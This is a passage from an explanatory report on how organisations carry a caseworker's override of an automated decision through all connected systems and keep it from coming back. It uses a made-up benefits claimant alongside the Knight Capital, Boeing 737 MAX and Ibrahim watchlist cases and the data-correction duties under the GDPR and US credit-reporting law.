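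OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page covers the same six months of 2026. It includes figures for government data requests and child sexual exploitation reports, but not for banned accounts, appeals or reinstatements. OpenAI reports on user complaints separately, in the yearly report the Digital Services Act requires for its EU services.

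## How does an override reach every component that acts on the decision?

When the caseworker finds in claimant C's favour, she changes only the case record. Her entry doesn't affect the other five places unless somebody has already connected them to the case record. Without that connection, staff have to correct each place by hand, and they will miss any they don't know about.

### Carrying out an override step by step

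An agency can carry an override through its own systems in seven steps:

1. Give the decision an identifier when the software makes it. Say the fraud decision about C is number 417.
2. Record its lineage.
3. Write the override to one authoritative record. Here this is the case record, which now holds version 2 of decision 417, "no fraud".
4. Send a correction to each component in the lineage.
5. Make each correction safe to repeat, so that sending it twice does no harm.
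6. Collect an acknowledgement from each component, and resend the correction if none arrives.
7. Compare all the copies with the authoritative record.

The identifier matters because C may have other business with the agency, such as a genuine debt from an old overpayment. If the entry for 900 in the debt ledger carries the number 417, staff can close that debt and leave the other one alone. If they can search only by her name, they might close both.

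The authoritative record settles disagreements between copies. If the payment engine holds "no fraud" and the debt ledger holds "fraud", staff check the case record and correct whichever copy differs from it. The precedence rule, not the authoritative record, determines what happens when the software later makes a new decision about C.

Corrections must be safe to repeat because networks lose messages. Suppose C still owes 750, and the agency tells the ledger to subtract 750 from the debt but gets no reply. Either the instruction never arrived, or the ledger carried it out and the reply was lost. If the agency sends the instruction again, the ledger may subtract 750 twice and show the agency owing C money. An instruction to set the balance of debt 417 to zero is idempotent, meaning it has the same result however often it arrives. Some corrections, such as a bank transfer, can't take this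 form, so the component has to store the ID number of every correction it has carried out and ignore repeats.

Messages can also arrive in the wrong order. The original instruction to stop C's payments might have failed and be waiting in a queue to be retried. If it arrives after the correction, it will stop her payments again, unless the payment engine rejects version 1 of a decision once it holds version 2.

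An acknowledgement should give the result of the correction, for example that the payment engine has cancelled stop 417 and scheduled a payment of 400. Confirmation that the engine has received a message is much less useful, because C could still get nothing next month. Even a reported result may be out of date an hour later if another process overwrites the value. The comparison in step 7 therefore reads what each component holds, and the agency should repeat the comparison after the next payment run.

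| Place | Correction | What the comparison looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Case record | Version 2 of decision 417: no fraud | This is the reference for the other five |
| Payment engine | Cancel stop 417 | No active stop, and a payment of 400 on the schedule |
| Debt ledger | Set debt 417 to zero | No balance and no collection order |
| Stored inputs for scoring | Delete the duplicate wage entry | One entry for that month |
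| Training data | Change C's label to "not fraud" | A label that matches the case record |
| Another agency's fraud list | Ask the other agency to remove C | Written confirmation, since C's agency can't read the list itself |

### What lineage has to record

Step 4 reaches only the components that step 2 recorded. *Decision Provenance* describes two ways to capture lineage, which it compares to tracking goods through a supply chain. With disclosed capture, developers add logging to each application and choose what it records. With observed capture, the platform the applications run on, such as the operating system, logs every movement of data between them.

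Each method misses something. The developers of the fraud software would probably log the instruction it sends to the payment engine, but not the analyst who copies the week's fraud scores into a spreadsheet every Friday, because they don't know about her. Observed capture might record the copying, but it produces huge volumes of data and works only within one computing environment. The paper predicts that organisations will need both, with staff adding by hand what no software can observe, such as their reasons for an action. It also mentions W3C PROV, a standard format for describing data, what happened to it and who was responsible. Using this format would help an agency combine records from different systems.

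*Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, by some of the same researchers, sets out which records to keep at each stage of a system's life. For propagating an override, the important records cover the actions that staff or software took to carry out the decision and any new processes it started. The paper calls for logging what actually happened, since daily practice often departs from written procedure. The agency's manual might mention only payments and debts, while the log shows that C's name also went to another agency. Such records are often missing because nobody thought they were relevant, which the paper calls "unwitting opacity".

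*Towards an accountable Internet of Things* (2021) adds system configurations and the state of a workflow to the list. The workflow's state matters because the agency can cancel the instruction to stop C's payments if the caseworker overrules the decision while that instruction is still waiting for the monthly run. A week later, the agency would have to put right a missed payment.

These papers propose designs. They do not test whether organisations that keep such records carry out more of their overrides.

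### Cached copies and calculated values

Many components keep a cached (temporary) copy of the decision so they don't have to fetch the original each time. A call-centre screen might show C as a fraud case for a day after the override because it loads a fresh copy only at night. The agency can wait for a copy to expire if it is only for display, but should immediately delete any copy that a component uses to decide whether to pay her.

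Correcting an input does not update the values already calculated from it. The software calculated C's score of 0.83 from the duplicated wages, and the score will stay at 0.83 after the duplicate is deleted until someone runs the calculation again. Other values may depend on the score, such as a "high risk" label or C's place in a queue for inspection. The agency has to correct the inputs first, then the score, then whatever depends on the score, so that it never recalculates from an old figure. It can probably leave some totals alone, such as last year's published count of fraud cases, if nobody uses them to make decisions about people.

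Machine learning makes this harder, because a correct change to one component can make another worse. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) describes several such problems, drawing on experience at Google. One, summed up as "Changing Anything Changes Everything", is that a model mixes its inputs, so changing one can alter how much weight the others carry. If a model has adapted to an input that was always slightly wrong, quietly correcting that input may suddenly change the model's output.

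Deleting one duplicate entry from C's file carries little risk of this kind, but repairing the income feed for every claimant carries more, because the fraud model may have been trained on thousands of duplicate wage entries. The agency should compare the model's scores before and after the repair.

Sculley and colleagues also describe "correction cascades". A team that wants slightly different results from an existing model may train a second model to adjust its output, and another team may build a third on the second. Improving the first model can make the final result worse, so the agency's lineage has to include models that use other models' output.

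### Components nobody listed

Sculley and colleagues call systems "undeclared consumers" if they use a model's output without the model's owners knowing. This happens easily when a model writes its results to a shared file or log. In C's agency, the team that plans home visits might read fraud scores from such a log. An investigator could then visit C months after the caseworker cleared her, because nobody knew to send that team a correction. Sculley and colleagues suggest restricting access. If every team has to register before it can read the scores, the agency can also use the register to see which teams need corrections.

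Undeclared consumers may be more common than survey answers suggest. *Technical Debt in AI-Enabled Systems* (Recupito, Pecorelli and colleagues) surveyed 53 practitioners in 2022, and 29 of the 37 asked about this problem said they never or rarely met it. But nearly half of the 53 worked in companies with ten or fewer people, where it is easier to know who uses what. Practitioners also mostly looked for such problems by hand, and the researchers suspect that they miss many. *On AI Safety and Security Technical Debt in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems* (Tukur, Adeyemo and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 60 studies and likewise concluded that many faults of this general type stay hidden and spread through connected systems.

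There is better evidence on the closely related problem of software keeping out-of-date results. *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines* (Mukhopadhyay and Nalla, 2026) examines 714 public machine-learning projects that use Data Version Control, a tool that divides a project into stages and stores each stage's results. Developers list what each stage depends on, and the tool reruns a stage only if something on its list changes. If the list is incomplete, the tool may fail to rerun a stage whose result is out of date.

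The researchers replayed 38,083 past changes to these projects. They found that:

- 54% of the stages that run Python code relied on at least one local code file that the developers had not listed;
- in 3.3% of changes, the tool would have kept a stage's result even though code or settings behind it had changed;
- 31% of projects had this problem at least once.

A manual check of 40 of these cases confirmed the missing dependency in 36, and in 14 the change had plausibly altered the result. Most missing dependencies therefore do no harm, which helps explain why developers leave them in place.

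Only 22 of the projects had five or more stars on the code-hosting site GitHub, so most are probably small and a poor guide to a benefits agency. But one belongs to a public body, the assessor's office in Cook County, Illinois, which publishes the software that produces the county's initial home valuations. In January 2024 its staff corrected one line of a script that calculates how uniform and fair the valuations are. They had not listed the script as a dependency, so the tool would have kept the statistics from before the correction.

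The replay found out-of-date results in 83 of 264 changes to the Cook County project. In August 2024 the staff added the scripts to the lists, and the replay found none in the next 141 changes. The replay reconstructs what the tool would have done, so it doesn't prove that the office ever relied on the wrong statistics, since staff could have forced a full run.

The best remedy was to stop relying on handwritten lists of dependencies. When Mukhopadhyay and Nalla added dependencies automatically, by tracing which files each stage's code imports, the share of changes with an out-of-date result fell from 3.3% to 0.4%. The share of stages that had to run rose only from 16.6% to 18.4%.

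Spot checks were much less effective. Rerunning a random 10% of the stored results and adding each missing dependency found would have prevented at most 22% of the affected changes. If staff check a fraction *ρ* of results, the probability that they never notice a missing dependency that matters on *n* occasions is (1 − *ρ*)ⁿ. With 10% checks and ten occasions, that is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%.

Spot checks are still a good way to find out that a list is incomplete. C's agency could pick a few completed overrides each month and search all its databases for the decision number and the claimant's name. If it finds C's old score in the home-visit team's files, it should correct that score and look for every other system that reads the same log.

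### How likely is it that every update succeeds?

Suppose each of the six updates for C succeeds 98% of the time. Suppose also that failures are independent, so a failure in one place makes a failure elsewhere no more likely. These figures are invented, but they show why high success rates for single components can mislead. The chance that all six updates succeed is

0.98⁶ = 0.886, or 88.6%.

More than one override in ten would leave the old decision in place somewhere. If the decision had gone to 20 places, the override would have a 67% chance of reaching all of them.

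Now suppose that the later comparison catches 95% of the failures and staff repair them. Each place then stays wrong in 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001 of cases, and the chance that all six are right is

0.999⁶ = 0.994, or 99.4%.

In 10,000 overrides, the number of people with at least one uncorrected record falls from about 1,140 to about 60. To get the same result without a comparison, the agency would have to raise the success rate of every update from 98% to 99.9%.

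In practice, failures often share a cause. If all six updates go through one message queue, and the queue is down for 2% of overrides, the chance that every update succeeds rises to 98%, but the remaining people get no correction at all. About 1,200 updates fail in 10,000 overrides whether the failures are independent or shared. Independent failures leave about 1,140 people with wrong records, usually one each, while the shared queue leaves 200 people with six each. Staff should find those 200 people more easily, because no component sends an acknowledgement for them.

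A shared cause leaves more records wrong when it also affects the comparison. Suppose a quarter of the failures happen because the agency's list gives an old address for a component, and the comparison uses the same list. The comparison then checks the old address and misses all of these failures. Each place now stays wrong in 0.005 + (0.015 × 0.05) = 0.00575 of cases. The chance that all six are right falls from 99.4% to 96.6%, so about 340 people in 10,000 have at least one wrong record instead of 60.

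None of these figures includes a seventh place that nobody listed. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla built a strict release check that compared every stored result with its listed dependencies. It stopped eight of the nine kinds of manipulation or fault they tried, but let through all 1,237 changes in which their replay had found a result that was out of date because a dependency was missing from the list. A comparison therefore needs at least one source of information that doesn't come from the list. For C, the agency could check whether 400 left its bank account.

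### Knight Capital, 2012

In August 2012 the American broker Knight Capital lost over $460 million after a software update reached only seven of its eight servers. The case concerned share orders, not decisions about people, but it shows in unusual detail how a partial update can fail and how a hasty reversal can make matters worse. This account follows *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) issued after investigating the case.

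Knight used an automated router that divided customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. One of the router's functions, Power Peg, used a running count of the shares traded to stop sending orders once it had filled the customer's order. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on the servers. In 2005 Knight moved the counting code to another part of the router and did not test Power Peg again. After that change, Power Peg would have kept sending orders without limit if anything had activated it.

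In July 2012 Knight was preparing for the New York Stock Exchange's new programme for small investors' orders. Knight's developers wrote code to replace Power Peg and reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting, that had once switched Power Peg on. The flag would start the new function on servers that had the new code, but it would start Power Peg on any server that didn't.

Technicians began installing the new code on 27 July, a few servers at a time, and one technician missed the eighth server. Nobody noticed, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check.

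On the morning of 1 August, an internal system at Knight sent 97 emails to a group of staff between about 8:01 and the market open at 9:30. The emails mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". They could have warned staff of the problem, but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff did not generally read them.

When trading began, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth started Power Peg and sent orders continuously. Another part of Knight's system had registered that the customers' orders had been filled, but this information never reached the router. In about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with unwanted holdings of about $3.5 billion in some stocks and short positions of about $3.15 billion in others. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of trading while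 the price moved by more than 10%, so other investors also gained or lost.

Senior staff at Knight saw a large position building up in one account as the market opened. The account had a $2 million limit, but no automatic control enforced it. The account also held positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the new ones came from. Knight had no procedure for such an incident, and its technology staff searched for the fault while the router kept trading.

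In one attempt to fix the problem, Knight Capital's staff uninstalled the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. Orders with the flag then activated Power Peg on those servers as well. The SEC does not say how much this added to the loss.

Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings (SEC, 2013). In its order, the SEC faulted Knight for lacking several safeguards, two of which correspond to the comparison in step 7. A second technician could have compared the eight servers before trading began. An automatic control could have compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it and shown within moments that far too many were going out.

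*SEC order explains Knight Capital systems failure* (2013), a commentary on J. R. Varma's blog, disagrees with the SEC's emphasis. It argues that the worst mistake was the failure to test Power Peg in 2005 and that the missed server was perhaps the least serious. It also disputes that the router needed its own controls, since Knight already checked orders before they reached it. If the router had to repeat those checks, the commentary argues, every routine in a program would have to ask for the customer's password again.

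The point about testing is good, because a working Power Peg would have stopped after filling each order. The password comparison is less convincing. The orders were correct when they entered the router, and the fault arose inside it, so no earlier check could have caught it.

### Finding the component at fault

The fault was on the one server that Knight's update had not reached. Staff removed the update from the other seven, which took away the only code that worked. Removing the most recent change is a natural response when a system fails just after an update, and it works if the update caused the fault on the servers that received it. If staff had compared the servers first, they would have seen that one differed from the rest.

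A benefits agency could make the same mistake. Suppose it sends all the corrections for C, but her next payment still doesn't arrive. Staff might conclude that the corrections caused a problem and withdraw them, which would bring back the debt and the duplicate wages. Restoring an earlier version of the fraud model would not help either, since that version would read the same wage records.

With lineage, staff can instead find out which instruction is blocking the payment. If the payment engine still holds version 1 of decision 417, one correction failed and staff need to resend only that correction. If the engine holds version 2 but also has a stop from decision 502, the software has made a new decision about C. Resending the correction for 417 would change nothing, and someone needs to review decision 502.

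The harm may continue while staff look for the fault. The SEC found that Knight needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. The agency collecting the debt from C can similarly suspend collection during the search. Suspending collection is a safer first step than undoing changes, because staff can resume it later without losing any information about what went wrong.

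### The costs and privacy risks of full lineage

Lineage is useful, but *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* advises agencies against recording everything, because storage is expensive and reviewers may not find what they need among too many records. Knight's 97 unread emails show that a recorded warning can still be useless. The paper proposes that records be relevant, accurate, proportionate, and comprehensible to the people who will use them.

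The records also pose a risk to the people they describe. The full lineage of decision 417 would contain C's wages, her benefits, a false accusation of fraud and the name of every body that received it. That record would allow the agency to clear her name everywhere, but it would also be another copy of the accusation. According to the paper, such records could expose people if they leak and could attract the interest of police or surveillance programmes.

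The agency can reduce the risk by keeping most of the content out of the lineage. To send corrections, it needs only the decision number, the version, the name of each component, the time and the result. Reviewers also need the input values the software used, but the agency can keep those in one place with tighter access and log everyone who opens them.

*Decision Provenance* leaves open the harder question of how long to keep the records. If the agency deletes C's lineage after a year and discovers the fault in the income feed after two, it will no longer know where her decision went. A sensible minimum would be to keep the records for as long as anyone can still challenge the decision or act on it. For a name on a fraud list, that could be many years.

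Record-keeping also affects staff. Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues (*Accountability Capture*, 2025) surveyed 100 practitioners and found evidence that some employees resist record-keeping that their organisations impose for accountability. They argue that people change how they work once they know a system records it. A log of overrides shows which caseworker overruled the software and how often. If managers treat a high number as a sign of poor work, caseworkers may start to leave wrong decisions in place. The agency could avoid much of this risk by restricting who can see the caseworker's name, since components can carry out a correction without it.

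*Decision Provenance* points out that lineage can establish who is liable for a harm, which gives organisations, too, an incentive to leave things out of their records. But the same records can also clear an organisation of blame. If C's name turns up on the fraud list a year after the override, C's agency can defend itself by showing that it sent the correction the same day and that the other agency confirmed it.

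## How is an overruled decision kept from coming back?

An override can reach every component in the agency and still fail a month later. The software may run again on the same inputs and produce the same output, or the agency may import an old copy of the decision, or of the data behind it, from outside. Repairing the underlying fault would prevent many of these failures, but that can take months, and the person affected needs protection as soon as the override is made.

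### Claimant C's next monthly score

Suppose the caseworker clears C on 20 March, and the fraud software scores every claim on the first of the month. If nobody has deleted the duplicated wage entry by 1 April, C scores 0.83 again, and the software issues decision 502 and stops C's payments. The caseworker's entry overrules decision 417 but does not mention 502.

Deleting the duplicate should help. Suppose it lowers C's score to 0.35. Many data feeds resend the whole year's records with each delivery, so the April delivery could restore the duplicate just before the software scores her claim. The table shows how two simple precedence rules would handle her case.

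| C's situation on 1 April | Score | If the newest entry wins | If the human entry always wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has deleted the duplicate | 0.83 | Payments stop, wrongly | Payments continue |
| Staff have deleted the duplicate | 0.35 | Payments continue | Payments continue |
| Staff deleted it, but the feed sent it again | 0.83 | Payments stop, wrongly | Payments continue |
| Staff deleted it, but C has an undeclared job | 0.88 | Payments stop, probably rightly | Payments continue, probably wrongly |

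Neither rule gets every case right. The agency needs a rule that can tell a returning duplicate from an undeclared job, although both produce a high score soon after an override.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

On the Boeing 737 MAX, software could act again after the pilots had countered it. The software, called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Boeing added it to make the control column feel as heavy near a stall as regulations require. MCAS responded to the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, as measured by a single sensor.

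Pilots could counter MCAS with their electric trim switches, which also move the stabiliser. But if the sensor kept giving a false high reading, MCAS reset when the pilot released the switch and gave another nose-down command five seconds later, according to the US aviation regulator, the FAA (2020). Each command moved the stabiliser by a fixed amount from its current position, so repeated commands could add up to more than the pilots could counteract with the control column.

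The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, describes how a Lion Air crew handled this fault on a flight from Denpasar to Jakarta on 28 October 2018. After three automatic nose-down movements, the captain used the cutout switches, which disconnect the electric trim altogether. A few minutes later he reconnected it, and the nose-down movements returned almost immediately. He disconnected it again, and the crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight.

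The crew had found an override that lasted, but little information about it reached the people who needed it. After landing, the cutout switches were returned to their normal position. In the maintenance log, the captain reported disagreements between the speed and altitude readings and a warning light. He did not mention the cutout switches, the stabiliser's movements or the stall warning that had shaken his control column throughout the flight. KNKT attributes the omissions to his incomplete understanding of how the faults were connected.

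The captain also filed a safety report with the airline, which described the trim system as "running to the wrong direction" but did not mention the cutout switches either. The safety department acknowledged it at about 8:30 the next morning, roughly two hours after the same aircraft crashed as Lion Air flight 610.

A complete log entry would have given both the engineer in Jakarta and the next captain a better chance of preventing the crash, but it might not have been enough. The engineer worked on the reported speed and altitude problems, and KNKT found that the instructions for those problems could not have led him to the faulty sensor. A cockpit message that would have pointed to the sensor did not work on this aircraft. As far as the cockpit recording shows, the next crew did not discuss the earlier faults in the log before departure.

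On flight 610, according to KNKT's timeline, MCAS activated 21 times in just over five minutes, and the crew countered it each time. The captain then handed control to the first officer, whose trim corrections were too short. The stabiliser setting fell from 5.4 units to 0.3 within about a minute, and the aircraft crashed, killing all 189 people on board.

The FAA's first remedy relied on pilots. In November 2018 it ordered crews to follow a revised procedure if the stabiliser moved by itself. In March 2019 a second 737 MAX, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, crashed after a similar false reading, killing 157 people. According to KNKT's summary of Ethiopia's preliminary findings, that crew used the cutout switches but could not get the manual trim to work.

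Regulators then grounded the aircraft, and the FAA decided that safety must not depend on how quickly a crew carries out an emergency procedure. Boeing changed MCAS in three main ways:

- It compares both sensors and does not act on their readings if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees.
- It can act only once during each period of high angle of attack. The trim switches no longer reset it, and it can act again only after the angle has returned to a low value.
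- It stops moving the stabiliser while the pilots can still control the aircraft with the column alone.

The redesigned MCAS can act again only after the aircraft's condition changes. C's agency could apply the same principle. A new month is not a change in her circumstances, so it should not allow the software to stop her payments again. The agency's task is harder in one respect, because it has to decide which changes in a person's life matter, while MCAS only has to check whether an angle has fallen.

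### What should a lasting override contain?

The software can't determine what to do on 1 April from the words "no fraud" in C's case record, so the caseworker, or the form she fills in, has to supply more information.

| Part of the override | Entry for C |
|---|---|
| Finding | The agency counted one month's wages twice; there was no fraud |
| Facts reviewed | The wage entries, claim form and bank statements on file on 20 March |
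| Scope | The duplicate wage entry, wherever the agency uses it |
| Precedence rule | The software may not stop payments on the reviewed facts, whatever the score |
| Temporary protection | For three monthly runs, only a person may stop C's payments |
| New facts that reopen the case | A new job, an undeclared bank account, or proof that the second wage payment was real |

Under the precedence rule, a caseworker's override stands unless the software's new output relies on a relevant fact that the caseworker did not review. If it does, the case reopens, and a caseworker should look at it before the payments stop. This handles both difficult cases in the first table. C's payments continue when the duplicate returns, because the caseworker has already reviewed it. The undeclared job is a new fact, so someone investigates it.

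If the agency retrains its model and C's unchanged record now scores 0.91, the override should stand, because the caseworker has already judged the same facts. But if the new model also uses data the caseworker never saw, such as a list of bank accounts linked to known frauds, a match on that list would be a good reason to reopen the case.

For this to work, the software has to recognise an old fact when it returns. If staff delete the duplicate, the next import has nothing to match against, and the entry looks new. Database engineers solve this with a tombstone, a marker that stays behind after a deletion and blocks the item if another system sends it again. In C's case, the tombstone could hold the employer, the month, the amount and the feed's reference number. It should be specific enough not to block a genuine second payment from another employer.

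#### Person, item or fact

An override of a single fact is usually safest. It protects C in every system that uses the wage entry, but leaves the agency free to act on anything else it learns about her.

An override can also cover an item, such as a post, a debt or a card transaction. For example, when a platform restores a video, an override on that video can keep the next automatic scan from removing it again. If the user later uploads a version with new footage, the platform can treat it as a different item.

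An override that covers the whole person makes sense when the software has confused two people. Suppose C shares a name and date of birth with another claimant who has committed fraud. Every new fact about that claimant could set off another false match, and overriding one fact at a time would not prevent the next one. The agency needs a lasting entry stating that C is not the other claimant, and it has to check that entry before it acts on any match between them.

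#### When should an override expire?

The finding that the agency counted one month's wages twice will stay true, so it needs no expiry date. The agency could delete the tombstone once no system can send the entry again.

C's protection from automatic stops, by contrast, is temporary. C needs it because staff may not yet have corrected every copy of the wages, and it can end after several runs have used the right ones. If the wages are still wrong after three months, the agency should extend the protection. When it ends, the agency should score C like any other claimant, using the corrected data. The agency must not bring back version 1 of decision 417, which could happen if the software stores the override as a temporary layer over the old decision.

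### Could a lasting override shield later fraud?

Exempting C from fraud checks for good would go further than the caseworker's finding, which was only that she had not committed this fraud. An agency might prefer the exemption because it would be simple and would protect her from errors nobody has found yet. But it would also cover anything she did later, and a dishonest claimant could provoke a false accusation to get one.

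An invented example gives an idea of the size of the risk. Suppose the agency has cleared 1,000 people. Without any protection, the same error stops payments again for 300 of them. If each loses 400 a month for three months, the agency wrongly withholds

300 × 1,200 = 360,000.

Now suppose the agency exempts all 1,000 permanently. Each year, 20 of them begin a fraud worth 400 a month, and the software would have caught 12 of the 20. Counting a full year's loss for each, the exemption costs 12 × 4,800 = 57,600 in the first year. Nothing stops these frauds, so the exemption costs another 115,200 in the second year and 172,800 in the third. The total passes 360,000 during the fourth year.

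About three of those frauds would fall within a three-month exemption, and they would cost at most 3,600 before ordinary scoring resumed. If staff corrected the data in that time, the exemption would protect the 300 people almost as well as a permanent one.

An honest claimant who loses her income twice may also lose her home, and a later back payment would not restore it. That is a strong reason to accept some missed fraud in the first few months, when the old error is most likely to return, but a much weaker reason to accept it for years. The agency can also use checks that do not interrupt payments, such as asking C about a new employer.

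### Ibrahim v. Department of Homeland Security

A precedence rule works only in systems the organisation controls. Another body that holds an old copy of the overruled decision can keep acting on that copy or send it back. Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford, spent eight years in court over a false entry in the US government's terrorist watchlists.

In November 2004 an FBI agent filled in a form to add a woman to several lists. He was supposed to tick the lists she should not be on, but he ticked the ones he wanted her on, which put her on the no-fly list by mistake. This was a human error, not an automated decision, but a central database then exported the entry to other agencies' lists. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Order for Relief* (2014) describes what happened next.

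On 2 January 2005, police at San Francisco airport handcuffed Ibrahim and held her for about two hours. Officials quickly decided that she did not belong on the no-fly list, told her they had removed her name, and let her fly the next day. Her status on the other lists kept changing.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| January 2005 | Off the no-fly list, but still in the central database and on lists for extra airport screening and visa checks |
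| December 2005 | Off the extra-screening list, but added at around this time to lists used by Australia and Canada |
| September 2006 | Removed from the central database |
| March 2007 | Put back |
| May 2007 | Removed again |
| October 2009 | Put back under a secret exception to the usual standard of evidence |

The trial record gives no reason for most of these changes. It also does not show whether her name was deleted from the other lists when it was deleted from the central database.

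The State Department revoked Ibrahim's student visa at the end of January 2005. She found out in March, when she could not board her flight back to the United States. Clearinghouse's case summary, *Ibrahim v. Department of Homeland Security*, attributes the revocation to the spread of the agent's error. The court found only that she had good reason to suspect a connection. The agent had meant to put her on the visa list, so she might have lost the visa even if he had filled in the form correctly.

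Ibrahim also tried the government's complaints procedure. About a year later she received a letter saying that officials had modified her records if they had found that a correction was warranted. It did not tell her whether they had found an error or corrected the copies. The agent learned of his mistake only in September 2013, when lawyers questioned him for the trial.

#### What the court ordered

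In January 2014 Judge William Alsup ordered the government to search all its terrorist watchlists for Ibrahim's name. It had to remove every reference to the 2004 mistake or add a correction in the same paragraph. Officials then had to certify under oath that they had done this and describe the steps they took for each list. The judge explained that correcting the central database would not automatically remove data already exported from it.

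The requirement to describe each step is the most useful part of the order for other organisations. A general assurance like the one in Ibrahim's letter takes no effort to give, but an official who must describe the search of each list, and who risks a charge of perjury, has a strong reason to do the search.

The order barred the government from relying on the 2004 form but left it free to nominate Ibrahim again properly. She still could not enter the country. The government had refused her visas in 2009 and 2013 based on separate, classified information, although it conceded at trial that she was not a threat to national security.

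If new facts can reopen an override and the organisation keeps them secret, the person can't tell whether they are really new. In Ibrahim's case, the judge read the classified material and confirmed that it differed from the 2004 mistake. A benefits agency rarely has such a good reason for secrecy, so it should normally tell C which new fact led it to reopen her case.

Court action is also far too slow for most people. Ibrahim sued in January 2006 and got the order eight years later, and the parties were still arguing about her lawyers' fees in 2020. Her experience with the complaints procedure was probably not unusual. The court cites a 2007 Justice Department audit in which 45% of the watchlist records connected with complaints were inaccurate, incomplete, out of date or wrongly included. Of 388 complaints closed over about two years, 20% led to the removal of the person's name. These figures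 cover only people who complained, so they probably overstate the error rate for the lists as a whole.

### Telling recipients under the GDPR

In the EU, Article 19 of the GDPR covers copies held elsewhere. An organisation that corrects or erases personal data must tell each recipient of the data, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. *Withdrawal of consent*, a briefing by the law firm Arthur Cox, explains this rule as it applies to erasure. If the person asks, the organisation must also tell her who the recipients are. C could therefore get the name of the agency that holds the fraud list and contact it herself.

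Article 19 sets no deadline for telling recipients about a correction, and it does not require the first agency to check that they have acted. Recipients have their own duty to keep accurate data, but C may have to enforce it separately. The GDPR's definition of a recipient also excludes public authorities that receive data for a particular inquiry. An investigator who once asked for C's file might therefore never hear of the correction, although a body that runs a permanent fraud list probably would.

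Article 19 also covers only those who received the data, but a correction can fail because of the organisation that supplied the data. This happened in the Belgian dispute behind *Case C-129/21* (2022), a judgment of the EU's Court of Justice. A customer of the phone company Telenet asked another company, Proximus, to remove their details from its telephone directories. Proximus did so, but it then received a routine update from Telenet that still contained the details, and its software listed them again.

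The court relied on the GDPR's general rules on accountability to go beyond Article 19. It held that Proximus had to tell both the companies it had sent the details to and the company that had supplied them. The law firm Wiggin explains that telling the supplier, a phone company, allows it to amend the list it automatically sends to directories. Proximus also had to take reasonable steps to inform search engines.

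The case concerned someone who had withdrawn consent, so it does not settle what an agency must do after a wrong fraud decision. But the accountability rules apply to all personal data, and C could reasonably argue that her agency must tell whoever supplies its income feed about the duplicate. A tombstone would still help her, because the supplier might take months to correct its file.

There is little evidence on how well organisations meet these duties. In 2025 data protection authorities examined how organisations handle requests for erasure, and the European Data Protection Board published the results in *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026). Thirty-two authorities took part and 764 organisations answered a questionnaire, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Delete and Disclose*. The questions covered the steps organisations take to inform recipients. Matheson's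 *EDPB publishes CEF report on the right to erasure* reports that the board identified seven recurring problems, including a lack of proper internal procedures.

An organisation with no procedure for erasure is unlikely to notify recipients reliably. But a questionnaire cannot show how many recipients deleted the data, and organisations that handle erasure badly may be reluctant to say so. The exercise also concerned erasure, while C mostly needs other bodies to correct the data they hold.

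### Credit reports in the United States

Judge Alsup compared the false watchlist entry to "a bad credit report that will never go away". A US law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, has specific rules to keep errors from persisting in credit reports. It covers consumer reporting agencies, which are companies that compile reports on people for lenders, employers and landlords. These agencies get much of their data from furnishers, such as banks and debt collectors, which often send a new file every month, so a deleted error can easily return.

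If a person disputes an item, the reporting agency normally has 30 days to investigate. It must correct or delete anything that is inaccurate or that it cannot verify. The Act then places duties on both companies:

- The reporting agency must have reasonable procedures to keep a deleted item from reappearing.
- It may reinsert the item only if the furnisher certifies that it is complete and accurate, and it must tell the person in writing within five business days of doing so.
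- A furnisher that finds its information was wrong must also correct it with every other nationwide reporting agency it sent it to. It must change, delete or permanently block the item in its own reporting.

Unlike Article 19, these rules place a check at the point where the error would re-enter the file, in case the supplier sends it again. The person also learns if the item returns, so she does not have to find out when another lender refuses her.

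The Act is weaker than the GDPR on telling past recipients about a deletion. The reporting agency has to notify a recipient only if the person asks it to and names that recipient, and only if the recipient received a report in the previous six months, or two years if it was for employment. A lender may keep using an old report if the person doesn't know about this right or forgets that she applied there.

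A certification is only as reliable as the check it is based on. If a bank's records still contain a debt that the borrower has repaid, an employee who compares the disputed item with those records will find that they match, and may certify the error in good faith. The check would be much stronger if the employee had to look at the payment itself. A deleted debt could also return despite the reinsertion rule if a collector sold it and the buyer reported it under a new account number, because the reporting agency's software might not recognise it as the same item.

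Deleted errors have returned despite these rules. In January 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator, ordered Equifax, one of the three largest reporting agencies, to pay $15 million. The bureau found that Equifax had mishandled disputes in several ways, including by letting deleted errors back into people's reports. The order does not show how often this happens across the industry.

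## How are the consequences of a wrong decision undone?

Correcting claimant C's records and stopping the error from returning protect her from further harm, but the agency still has to deal with the harm the wrong decision has already done. It can restore some things to what they should have been. For others it can only pay money or offer a substitute, and some harm cannot be repaired.

| Person affected | What the organisation can restore | What it can only compensate for | What nobody can repair |
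|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits claimant | Missed payments, money wrongly collected | A late-rent fee, weeks of worry | A death |
| Video maker | The video, withheld advertising revenue | Viewers lost while the video was down | A campaign video that returns after the election |
| Student | The correct grade | A place on a course that is now full | A year spent waiting |

A consequence that can be reversed at first may become irreversible as time passes. A university can restore a student's place on Monday if it is still free, but once another applicant accepts it on Thursday, the university can only offer something else. The Platform Work Directive similarly provides for compensation where a platform can no longer rectify its decision.

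### Compensating actions and sagas

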